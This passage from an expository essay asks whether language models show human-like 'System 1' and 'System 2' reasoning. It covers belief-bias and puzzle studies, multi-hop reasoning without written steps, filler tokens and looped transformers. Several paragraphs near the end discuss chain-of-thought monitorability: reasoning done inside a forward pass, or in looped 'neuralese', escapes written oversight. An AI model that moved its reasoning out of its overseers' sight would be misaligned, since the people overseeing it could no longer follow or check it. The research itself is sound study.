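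No finite reasoner can meet that standard, because even one fact has infinitely many consequences. For example, "ravens have wings" implies "ravens have wings or the moon is made of cheese," and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. At best, a person or a machine could work out consequences when asked, and for some questions that would take longer than anyone can wait.

György and colleagues' demand for correctness on every well-formed question therefore has to cover fewer questions or allow "I don't know" as an answer. The demand is realistic for if-then rules, because a simple procedure finds everything that follows from them. It starts with the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. For harder logic, a reasoner can still be sound, meaning it never asserts anything that does not follow,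 even if it is not complete, meaning it cannot derive everything that does.

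## Reasoning tests given to both people and models

The best way to test the similar-errors interpretation is to give people and models the same questions, then compare which ones they miss and which wrong answers they give. Average scores are not enough, because a person and a model can both score 50% and miss different questions. The questions also have to be new, since famous puzzles and their solutions are all over the internet.

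### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an answer that comes to mind quickly and is wrong. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, prepared 150 new puzzles of the test's three types and gave them to OpenAI models and to 455 people, each of whom saw one puzzle of each type.

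- A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. How much is the camera? (20 cents; the tempting answer is 40.)
- If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? (7 hours; the tempting answer is 4.)
- A bat colony doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When is the cave half full? (Day 59; the tempting answer is 30.)

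| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie (a smaller version) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (the largest) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smaller models mostly failed to understand the puzzles. Larger models understood them well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and davinci-003 gave it more often than people did. In later models, this error almost disappeared. No model in the table has a mix of answers like the human one, so the resemblance to people is limited to one stage in the models' development.

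Most of ChatGPT's answers included written steps. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the models to answer as briefly as possible, without explanation, GPT-4 was still right 88% of the time and gave the tempting wrong answer 10% of the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. A neural network's immediate answer is therefore not always the one a hurried person would give.

They also wrote 50 trick questions that need no arithmetic, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?", which falsely assumes that whales have gills. People went along with the false assumption 64% of the time and corrected it 26% of the time, compared with 72% and 18% for davinci-003. The model was counted as going along with an assumption only if it got the underlying fact right when asked separately, so these answers were inconsistent with what it knew. ChatGPT corrected the assumption 74%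 of the time with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4, without writing out any reasoning first.

### Arguments with unbelievable conclusions

"No animals are reptiles. All snakes are animals. Therefore no snakes are reptiles." The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false, so belief and logic pull in opposite directions. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to several hundred people and five models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. (Lampinen also led the later experiments on fine-tuning Gemini.)

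The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…" with "bigger than seas" or "smaller than seas". People and models were nearly always right, and believability had no significant effect on accuracy. Syllogisms were harder, and people and all the models did better on them when belief and logic agreed. The main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. People, GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 were more sensitive to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. The answers of Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable.

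People and models also tended to struggle with the same syllogisms. When people were 10 percentage points more accurate on one problem than on another of the same type, the models were on average about 5 points more accurate on it too. Earlier research had found that people show less belief bias when they choose between a valid and an invalid argument than when they judge one argument alone. Similarly, Chinchilla was highly accurate and showed little bias when it had to pick the right conclusion from a list of all the possible ones, so it had more trouble judging arguments "valid" or "invalid" than deducing conclusions.

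Some of these results depend on the scoring. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much the question raised each option's probability, compared with a prompt that contained only the instructions, and took the option with the largest increase as the model's answer. When they used the raw probabilities instead, several models answered "valid" for every syllogism. The models that still varied their answers showed the same content effect.

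*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) removes belief from the task by using syllogisms about groups with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. Of the 64 ways to combine two premises, 27 have a valid conclusion and 37 have none. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 139 people chose between eight conclusions and "nothing follows". PaLM 2 models of four sizes chose from the same options and were instructed to think step by step.

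On the 27 forms that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. Every form that was hard for the models was also hard for people. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists (provided there are any bakers), and people chose it 3% of the time. PaLM 2 did very badly on this form at every size, and the larger models did no better. People were barely better than chance on "some bakers are artists, no bakers are chemists", but the two larger models did much better.

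The order of the terms also affected both people and models. When the first premise relates artists to bakers and the second relates bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that start with artists, although the order doesn't affect what logically follows. All four models also favored these conclusions, somewhat more strongly than people did.

The claim that the models beat people needs a qualification, because the models almost never answered "nothing follows" on the 37 forms without a conclusion. People are also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so. A model that got 75% on the 27 forms with a conclusion and zero on the other 37 would score $0.75 \times 27/64$, or about 32%, overall. Eisape and colleagues found that other ways of asking could get the models to answer "nothing follows", so some of this failure comes from the prompt.

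They also tested Meta's Llama 2 models, which were about as accurate as people on average but got different questions wrong. For example, the models did poorly on "some artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists", which people find easy. The view that models make errors similar to people's fits PaLM 2 much better than Llama 2.

Finally, they compared PaLM 2's answers with those of a program that simulates human reasoning. The program represents a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them, and sometimes searches for a counterexample. A setting called "System 2" controls how often it searches. The larger the PaLM 2 model, the more its answers resembled those of simulations that searched often, even when the researchers compared only the wrong answers. This similarity in answers does not show that the models search for counterexamples.

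### The card task

Most people fail the Wason card task when its rule is about letters and numbers, and even mathematicians get such versions right less than half the time. Studies have found that people do much better with a familiar social rule, such as "if they are drinking alcohol, then they must be 21 or older". When the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose to turn over the beer and 16 cards.

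Lampinen and colleagues had people and models choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right 17% of the time. A regression in their preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), implies that people in the first experiment chose correctly about 6% of the time with arbitrary rules and 15% with realistic ones. They did worse than chance on arbitrary rules because they tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. Only the slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, and only on realistic rules.

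The models also did better with realistic rules, but they were generally more accurate than people. The larger PaLM 2 was right more than 75% of the time on every type of rule when scored by plain probabilities. The models chose the two cards named in the rule less often than people did, and more often chose a card the rule does not apply to, such as the soda. Scoring by plain probabilities also made some models' mistakes look more like people's. The rules that people found hardest were not reliably the hardest for the models, unlike in the syllogism task.

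The researchers then scrambled the realistic rules. Models still did well above chance on rules that made no sense, such as requiring a medical degree of everyone who flies abroad, and PaLM 2 did even better on these than on the sensible ones. Models fell to about chance when a rule contradicted common sense, as in "if the clients are skydiving, then they must have a wetsuit". People did poorly on both kinds of rule. So familiar things helped models even when the scenario was unfamiliar.

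### When people reject a valid argument

Belief bias comes from paying too much attention to content, but models can also pay too little. Suppose that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. By the rule "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", Anne is in Stockholm. People who know that Stockholm is in Sweden do not draw this conclusion. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, built 12,800 such items and paired each with an ordinary one, for example by replacing Sweden with Germany. They asked seven models for an immediate yes or no, and gave credit for a pair only if the model accepted the conclusion of the ordinary item and rejected the conclusion of the other. Random answers would score 25%.

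The best model, Llama 3 8B, scored 61%. The much larger Llama 3 70B scored 50%, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 7%. Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o accepted every ordinary conclusion, but they also accepted most of the odd ones. The models could place every remaining city in the right country, since Chan and colleagues had removed those that any model got wrong.

It is debatable whether "yes" is a mistake. The conclusion is formally valid, and some prompts asked whether the premises "entail" it. Adding the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden makes the premises contradictory, and in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. Chan and colleagues count "no" as correct because people usually rejected such conclusions in earlier experiments, which used a few dozen handmade items. They did not test their own items on people.

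For the view that models and people make similar errors, it matters more that their answers differ than whose answers are right. An associative reasoner that judged by plausibility would reject a conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm but not in Sweden. These models answered immediately and followed the form of the argument where people follow its content.

### Why the errors overlap

The architecture of neural networks allows intuitive errors, but training largely decides whether a model makes them. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by fine-tuning davinci-003 for conversation, so the two probably have about the same size and structure. Yet tempting answers to the reflection puzzles fell from 80% with davinci-003 to 15% with ChatGPT. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 are also both transformers, but they struggled with different syllogisms.

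Another possibility is that the models had seen the tests. This could explain correct answers better than human-like mistakes, since the solutions to famous puzzles are easy to find. It cannot easily explain the content effects that Lampinen and colleagues found, because their problems were new. But a new puzzle can still be of an old type. Hagendorff and colleagues showed davinci-003 some solved puzzles before asking it a new one of the same type:

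| Puzzle type | Correct with no examples | Correct with examples | Shortcut that gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailors | 2% | 92% (after 2) | repeat the time in the question |
| Bats in a cave | 12% | 92% (after 7) | subtract one day |
| Potato and camera | 0% | 78% (after 30) | subtract the difference from the total and halve the result |

A model trained on enough of these puzzles could have learned shortcuts for answering them correctly and immediately, without reasoning any better in general. ChatGPT's scores on the puzzles are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. ChatGPT also improved on the trick questions, which is stronger evidence because they are too varied for a single shortcut to work.

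Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce human-like errors. Models may copy bad arguments that people wrote, or they may learn that believable statements are more common than unbelievable ones, which helps them predict text and misleads them only on unusual problems. People may rely on believability for a similar reason, since most situations they reason about are familiar.

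The two explanations, copying and reliance on believability, predict different things where believability plays no part. The syllogisms about artists and bakers have no believable answer, yet PaLM 2 repeated the most common human fallacies and the preference for a certain order of terms, which copying explains better. But a model that only copied people should not do better than them on the card task, or solve syllogisms that most people get wrong. Eisape and colleagues find "only partial support" for copying, and suggest that the computer code in PaLM 2's training data may have taught it more exact reasoning. Reliance on believability is consistent with belief bias itself and with the overlap between validity and plausibility that Bertolazzi and colleagues found inside other models. Both processes are probably at work. Separating them would require training models on different mixtures of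 text and comparing their errors, which none of these studies did.

### Bias and nudges in newer models

Studies from 2026 test whether models resemble people more broadly, giving biased quick answers that deliberation corrects. *DERELAB* (2026) tests how models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. It finds confirmation bias, a tendency to keep the first conclusion, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and reports that a "thinking" mode suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B.

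Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) found in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that more reasoning did not always help. They set up an online grocery shop and had 3,600 AI agents, running on six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose one of two products in each of six categories. In some shops, one product was selected by default. In others, a label marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers classed the default as a Type 1 nudge because it works on people automatically, and the label as Type 2 because a shopper has to think about it.

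| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label with the highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The figures are the estimated share of choices that went to the nudged product. On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the label, as the researchers had predicted from dual-process theory. The effects varied widely between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, the level expected by chance. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised acceptance of the labelled product from 91% to 99%.

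A single process that weighs the evidence for longer would be a simpler explanation for both shifts, because customer satisfaction is a reason to prefer a product and being already selected is not. The comparison with humans also provides little support for the dual-process account. In the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted, people who enjoy effortful thinking differed only weakly and inconsistently from others in their response to the nudges, and people overall were less susceptible to them than the agents were.

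*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) compared networks of related words, using free associations (doctor, hospital) to represent System 1 and definitions and categories (doctor, medical professional) to represent System 2. In the human data, gender stereotypes were weaker in the System 2 networks. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed no consistent pattern. However, the human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database. The difference in bias may therefore reflect a difference between ordinary people and a reference work rather than between two systems in the same mind.

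### Response time, mental load and the sense of conflict

Besides errors, psychologists base the case for two kinds of thinking on response times, mental load and the sense that two answers conflict.

Response time has the clearest counterpart in models. For models that answer without writing out their reasoning, Lampinen and colleagues compared it with confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. On comparisons and syllogisms, models were less confident about problems that took people longer, even after controlling for the type of problem and whether the answer was right. The card task showed no such link. For models that write out their reasoning, researchers count the tokens in that reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study by de Varda and colleagues in which the length of the reasoning correlated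 with human response times on seven tasks, with coefficients from 0.34 to 0.89.

Some of that agreement could come from question length, since longer questions take people more time to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removes the effect of length and still finds a strongly significant correlation for GPT-OSS-120B on problems that ask for the best explanation. The link is not general. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which uses made-up words, OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write more about items that took people longer, though not consistently across experiments, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no relation. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing how much two GPT-OSS models could reason did not change how closely their effort matched people's. Harder problems take more steps for almost any reasoner, so a match in effort shows that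 the same problems are hard for people and models, but it is not evidence that either has two systems.

Telling a model to answer without explanation is roughly equivalent to putting a person under time pressure. These comparisons include no equivalent of mental load. An experiment to test it would make a model keep track of something irrelevant while it reasons, then check whether its errors shift towards the believable answer, not just whether its overall accuracy drops.

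Models in the study by Lampinen and colleagues were less confident when a conclusion went against common beliefs. In the Stockholm test, all six models whose probabilities Chan and colleagues could read were less sure of a "yes" when they accepted an odd conclusion than when they accepted an ordinary one. Llama 3 8B's average confidence was 77% for odd conclusions and 90% for ordinary ones, but Gemma 2's was 98% and almost 100%. These results are suggestive evidence of conflict, but lower confidence, like belief bias itself, does not require a second system. In their preprint, Lampinen and colleagues propose looking inside models for a mechanism that detects and settles such conflicts, but they did not test for one.

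## Answers with and without written reasoning

Response times and confidence show which questions are hard for a model, but little about what its written steps contribute. On the written-reasoning reading, only those steps count as System 2. To test this, researchers give a model the same questions twice, first asking for an immediate answer and then letting it write out its steps. The weights are the same both times, so a large difference has to come from the writing. If the reading is right, immediate answers should be poor whenever one inference depends on another, however many facts the model knows.

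### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked GPT-3 models questions such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Bieber's birth year and the list of Masters winners are both easy to find online, but hardly any text brings them together. The compositionality gap is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both parts correctly on their own:

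$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both parts right but the whole wrong}}{\text{questions with both parts right}}$$

If a model knows both facts needed for each of 200 questions but answers only 120 correctly, its gap is 40%. The GPT-3 models had a gap of about that size, and it did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models knew more facts and so answered more questions correctly, but they still failed on about the same proportion of the questions for which they knew both facts. The gap narrowed when the models wrote out and answered the intermediate questions before giving a final answer.

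A gap of 40% means that the models answered 60% of the questions correctly. Either they could sometimes take two hops without writing anything, or they had another way to reach the answer. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for the System 1 view than it first seemed, even though a larger network seemed to gain memory without gaining any ability to reason.

### Ruling out shortcuts

Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and a model that had often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without using the year. A model that had learned only that "United States" often follows "the country of" wouldn't need her name either.

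Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove every question with such a shortcut. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and dropped any question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names. When they tested a model, they also left out questions that it might guess from part of the wording, and replies in which it named the bridge before the answer. (Companies don't publish the training text of most models, so the public collections are a stand-in. As a check, the researchers also searched the web for documents containing both names, and the main result held.)

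The filtering matters because 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered using shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also criticise the questions by Press and colleagues, who assumed that certain facts rarely appear together but did not count how often they do.

They tested 41 models on the 7,232 questions that remained. Their score, latent composability, is the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing the bridge, among those for which it gets both facts right. This equals 100% minus the compositionality gap. The best models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country, as in "The name of the national anthem of this person's country of birth is", but about 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question.

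Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 have a year as the bridge, because the filter removed most of the others. Only 166 have a country, so the 80% comes from a small sample. Averaged over the whole set, the models would have seemed hardly able to take two hops. The same models did much better when they gave their answers after a chain of thought, and about equally well on every type of bridge. These answers also improved clearly with model size, whereas immediate answers improved only slightly.

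There are two possible reasons why years are so much harder than countries. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that relations like those involving years are harder to combine, but it covers only transformers with one layer. Models may also get less practice with years. Ordinary text often refers to countries indirectly ("the country's anthem", "its capital"), but almost nobody identifies a year as the year of an actress's birth in order to say who hosted the Olympics. In the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, a fact could serve as the second hop only if the network had already used it that way. If large models work similarly, they would succeed with countries and fail with years.

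The researchers also looked for the bridge in the models' hidden states and found it more often for the types of question that models answered well. In many year questions, the models may therefore have failed at the first hop, by not representing the year clearly enough for a second lookup to use it.

These results suggest that how well a model reasons in a single forward pass depends on what the question is about. The same models went from 80% to 5% when the bridge changed from a country to a year, although the logical form of the questions stayed the same.

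### How far unwritten reasoning has come

The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier. By January 2026, the best models could answer two-hop and sometimes three-hop questions designed to make shortcuts difficult. Most of these questions use a number from one fact to look up another. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires knowing that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the nth US state to join the union, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

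OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, correctly answered 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Accuracy fell faster with each hop than it would if every hop had the same chance of failing. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at each hop with probability $q$, independently of the others, its two-hop score implies

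$$q^2 = 0.60, \qquad q \approx 0.775, \qquad q^3 \approx 0.46, \qquad q^4 = 0.36.$$

It should then have answered 46% of the three-hop questions but answered 34%, and it should have answered 36% of the four-hop questions but answered almost none. Longer chains seem to hit a limit, such as too few layers left for the last lookup. The comparison is rough because the longer questions also use different facts.

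Other questions separate the number of facts from the number of steps that depend on one another. In January 2023, an AI researcher predicted that in three years models would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death if they couldn't write anything down. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered correctly (168) in all 128 attempts. A harder version asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (82). Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time under its best conditions.

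Larger sets of similar questions gave the same result. When models had to add two recalled numbers, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right and Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When they also had to name the element with that atomic number, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. Naming the element is easy alone, but the model can't do it until it has the sum. It can recall the two numbers at the same time. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in a tiny transformer, which learned to compare two people's ages systematically but not to chain two facts.

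The Gemini figures are less certain than those for Claude, because Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To get immediate answers, the tester wrote the beginning of the model's reply, included twenty solved examples in the prompt, and marked a reply wrong if it came with any reasoning. The model had probably seen little like this in training, so the method may have lowered its scores. There is also a small chance that the scores are too high because the service relaying the requests sometimes left out the model's reasoning.

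### Filler tokens

The best scores came from prompts with meaningless text after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

| | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler, and the Claude models improved smoothly on two-hop questions as the filler or the repetitions increased.

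A list of numbers could help a model name an element because a transformer computes a hidden state for every token in its input, and the final token can draw on all of them. Each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. It could use these positions to look up several possible bridges at once, or to look up the same one more than once.

Unlike written reasoning, filler doesn't give the network more sequential steps, because no result returns from a later layer to an earlier one. Filler still nearly doubled some scores, so a shortage of sequential steps cannot fully explain why immediate answers fail.

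Filler also has no obvious equivalent in dual-process theory. An irrelevant second task takes up people's working memory and makes their reasoning worse, whereas irrelevant numbers improved these models' performance. The comparison isn't exact, because the models only had to read the numbers, not remember them, but it shows that likening a forward pass to a person's hurried thinking can be misleading.

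The researcher also put the facts in the prompt, giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible starting point and its answer, such as years and Nobel laureates. When the tables and the question were repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, without writing out any steps. So it has enough layers for four lookups in a row when each one only requires finding matching text. Recalling a fact from the weights probably takes more layers, because the network first has to build a representation of the person or thing.

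### Why small models still fail

A newer part of *Physics of Language Models* reports much worse results, even though the facts were in the prompt. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Each test prompt gave three birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three links, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". A random guess among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

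No model reliably did better than guessing on what Allen-Zhu calls arguably the simplest two-hop question without written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models did well on standard benchmarks, where the best 8-billion-parameter transformer matched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

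Scale is the most obvious difference between Opus 4.5, which can follow four links in its prompt, and these models, which can't follow two. Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their models, but the models surely have far more than 8 billion parameters.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could often combine two facts in its prompt. Allen-Zhu's models were trained on far less text. His best transformer matched Llama 3.1 8B's benchmark scores with about a fifteenth of the training tokens. Balesni's version of Llama had also been further trained to follow instructions, while Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pre-training. He doubts that later training would add the ability to combine facts, since in his view it mostly sharpens skills a model already has.

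The tasks also differ. In the birth-year test, the model has to link arbitrary names on the spot, because it learned nothing in training about who shares a birthday with Ann. Real facts are already linked to many other things by the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter models in Shi's experiments correctly answered about half of the two-hop questions about facts they had learned in pre-training. A small model can therefore chain familiar facts and still fail on a simple chain of arbitrary ones.

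Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn the two-hop question and then fail at three hops. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. By early 2026 they could manage three hops on recalled facts but not four. He recommends adding simple reasoning examples to the training text well before the first trillion tokens, so that a network's hidden states adapt to reasoning while it is still learning facts. This advice is plausible because the mixture of facts and conclusions strongly affected the small networks of Wang and colleagues, but the 64 runs don't test it, since they all used the same kind of text.

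### What makes immediate answers better

Unwritten reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The researchers measured prediction by perplexity, which is the training loss averaged over tokens and put back on the scale of probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

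Models with lower perplexity after pre-training reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture also helped. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same link. The post argues that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to better performance without written reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has.

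Allen-Zhu's results weakly support the same conclusion. Of his transformers, the 8-billion-parameter ones had the lowest perplexity and were the only ones that did better than guessing on the birth-year question. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the standard 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 9.60, compared with 11.45 for the 3-billion-parameter one.

A correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning can't show that better prediction causes better reasoning, because companies usually lower perplexity by using larger networks and more data, either of which might help by itself. But the correlation weakens the explanation that models answer inconsistently because the training objective teaches associations and doesn't reward inference. When a document leads up to a conclusion, a network that can work out the conclusion will predict the next word better than one that can't. The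 objective therefore rewards inference somewhat, although the reward may be small and may affect a model only after it has learned easier ways to lower its loss.

The more direct way to improve immediate answers is to give the network more steps. Normally this means adding layers, which makes the model larger and more expensive to run. A looped transformer, or one with recurrent depth, uses the same layers several times. It feeds the hidden states from a block of layers back into the start of that block, and outputs a token only after the last round. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a 2025 Google paper which found that $k$ layers run $L$ times could come close to an ordinary model with $k \times L$ layers on several reasoning tasks.

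Looping addresses two of the faults that researchers found in ordinary networks. If a bridge forms too late for the layers holding the second fact, it can still reach them in the next round. And because every round uses the same weights, a fact that the network learned to look up in one round can be looked up in any of them, so the upper layers don't need a second copy. Biran's back-patching did something similar by hand, and Zhang's looped network did it automatically.

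In September 2026, *The Information*, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the report. Pachocki did say that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

By this measure, the change is modest. Running a 28-layer network twice gives 56 layers in sequence for each token, while writing 100 tokens of reasoning gives up to 2,800. A loop does carry more from one round to the next, because it passes on the complete hidden states, each with thousands of numbers. A written step returns only one token to the first layer, and a choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens holds at most 17 bits of information. So one loop might do more than one written token, but Astra can't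 run many loops before it has to write something.

Looped networks are a bigger problem for the view that written reasoning is System 2 than the size of the effect is. If System 2 is a slow process that works step by step and keeps intermediate results, then a network that runs through its layers ten times before answering has some of System 2 without writing anything.

### Where writing helps, does nothing or hurts

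Written reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics and formal logic and very little elsewhere, according to *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024), which reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, answers with and without written reasoning were almost equally accurate unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

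Dual-process theory leads us to expect that written reasoning helps most where intuition offers a tempting wrong answer. Sprague and colleagues found something closer to a rule that it helps where there are many exact steps with results to keep track of. The bat-and-ball problem fits both explanations because it has a tempting wrong answer and an equation to solve. Long multiplication fits only the second, since people have no strong intuition about 4,873 × 926, but writing out the partial products helps.

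Better support for the dual-process account comes from tasks on which thinking makes people perform worse. For example, describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave models six tasks based on findings like this. Writing out their reasoning made the models clearly worse at three of them: recognising faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and judging whether a string of letters follows the same hidden grammar as a set of examples. On the grammar task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering immediately.

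A person learns such a grammar by getting a feel for it, and may do worse after trying to state a rule. The models may have failed in the same way, since a chain of thought commits them to an explicit rule, which can be wrong even when the network's immediate judgment is good. On the other three tasks, however, deliberation harms people but didn't harm the models in the same way. The models matched the human pattern on half the tasks, which is suggestive, but this could also be because some regularities are easier to compute from hundreds of examples at once than to put into words.

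Results are mixed for reasoning about other people's beliefs. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, on three benchmarks. HiToM uses stories with deceptive characters and asks about beliefs within beliefs, up to what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. Each table cell gives accuracy without built-in reasoning, then with it.

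| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt on ToMATO and usually hurt on HiToM. OpenAI's o3 also scored lower on HiToM at its highest reasoning setting (69.3%) than at its lowest (83.8%), though the setting made almost no difference on ToMATO.

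Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation collapses on hard social questions, but their output limit may explain the result instead. They capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, or 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at the usual rate of about four characters per English token. Many of its errors may therefore be chains that were cut off before they reached an answer. Harder questions need longer chains, so they would also hit the limit more often.

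Another of their experiments fits this suspicion. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% with unrestricted reasoning and 55.8% with none, so some written reasoning helped. A short chain may be better than a long one, or the model may simply have had time to finish.

Short written reasoning also helped models that normally answer immediately. When Gong and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step, its HiToM score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. These starting scores are 2.9 and 6.1 points lower than the ones in the table, so part of the gain may come from differences between runs.

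DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM without the multiple-choice options. With the options, their written reasoning tended to be a search for the best-fitting option instead of a deduction that followed the story from the beginning. This doesn't refute the dual-process account, in which Type 2 thinking can also justify an answer that came from elsewhere. But it means that a long chain of thought is poor evidence that a model has deduced its answer.

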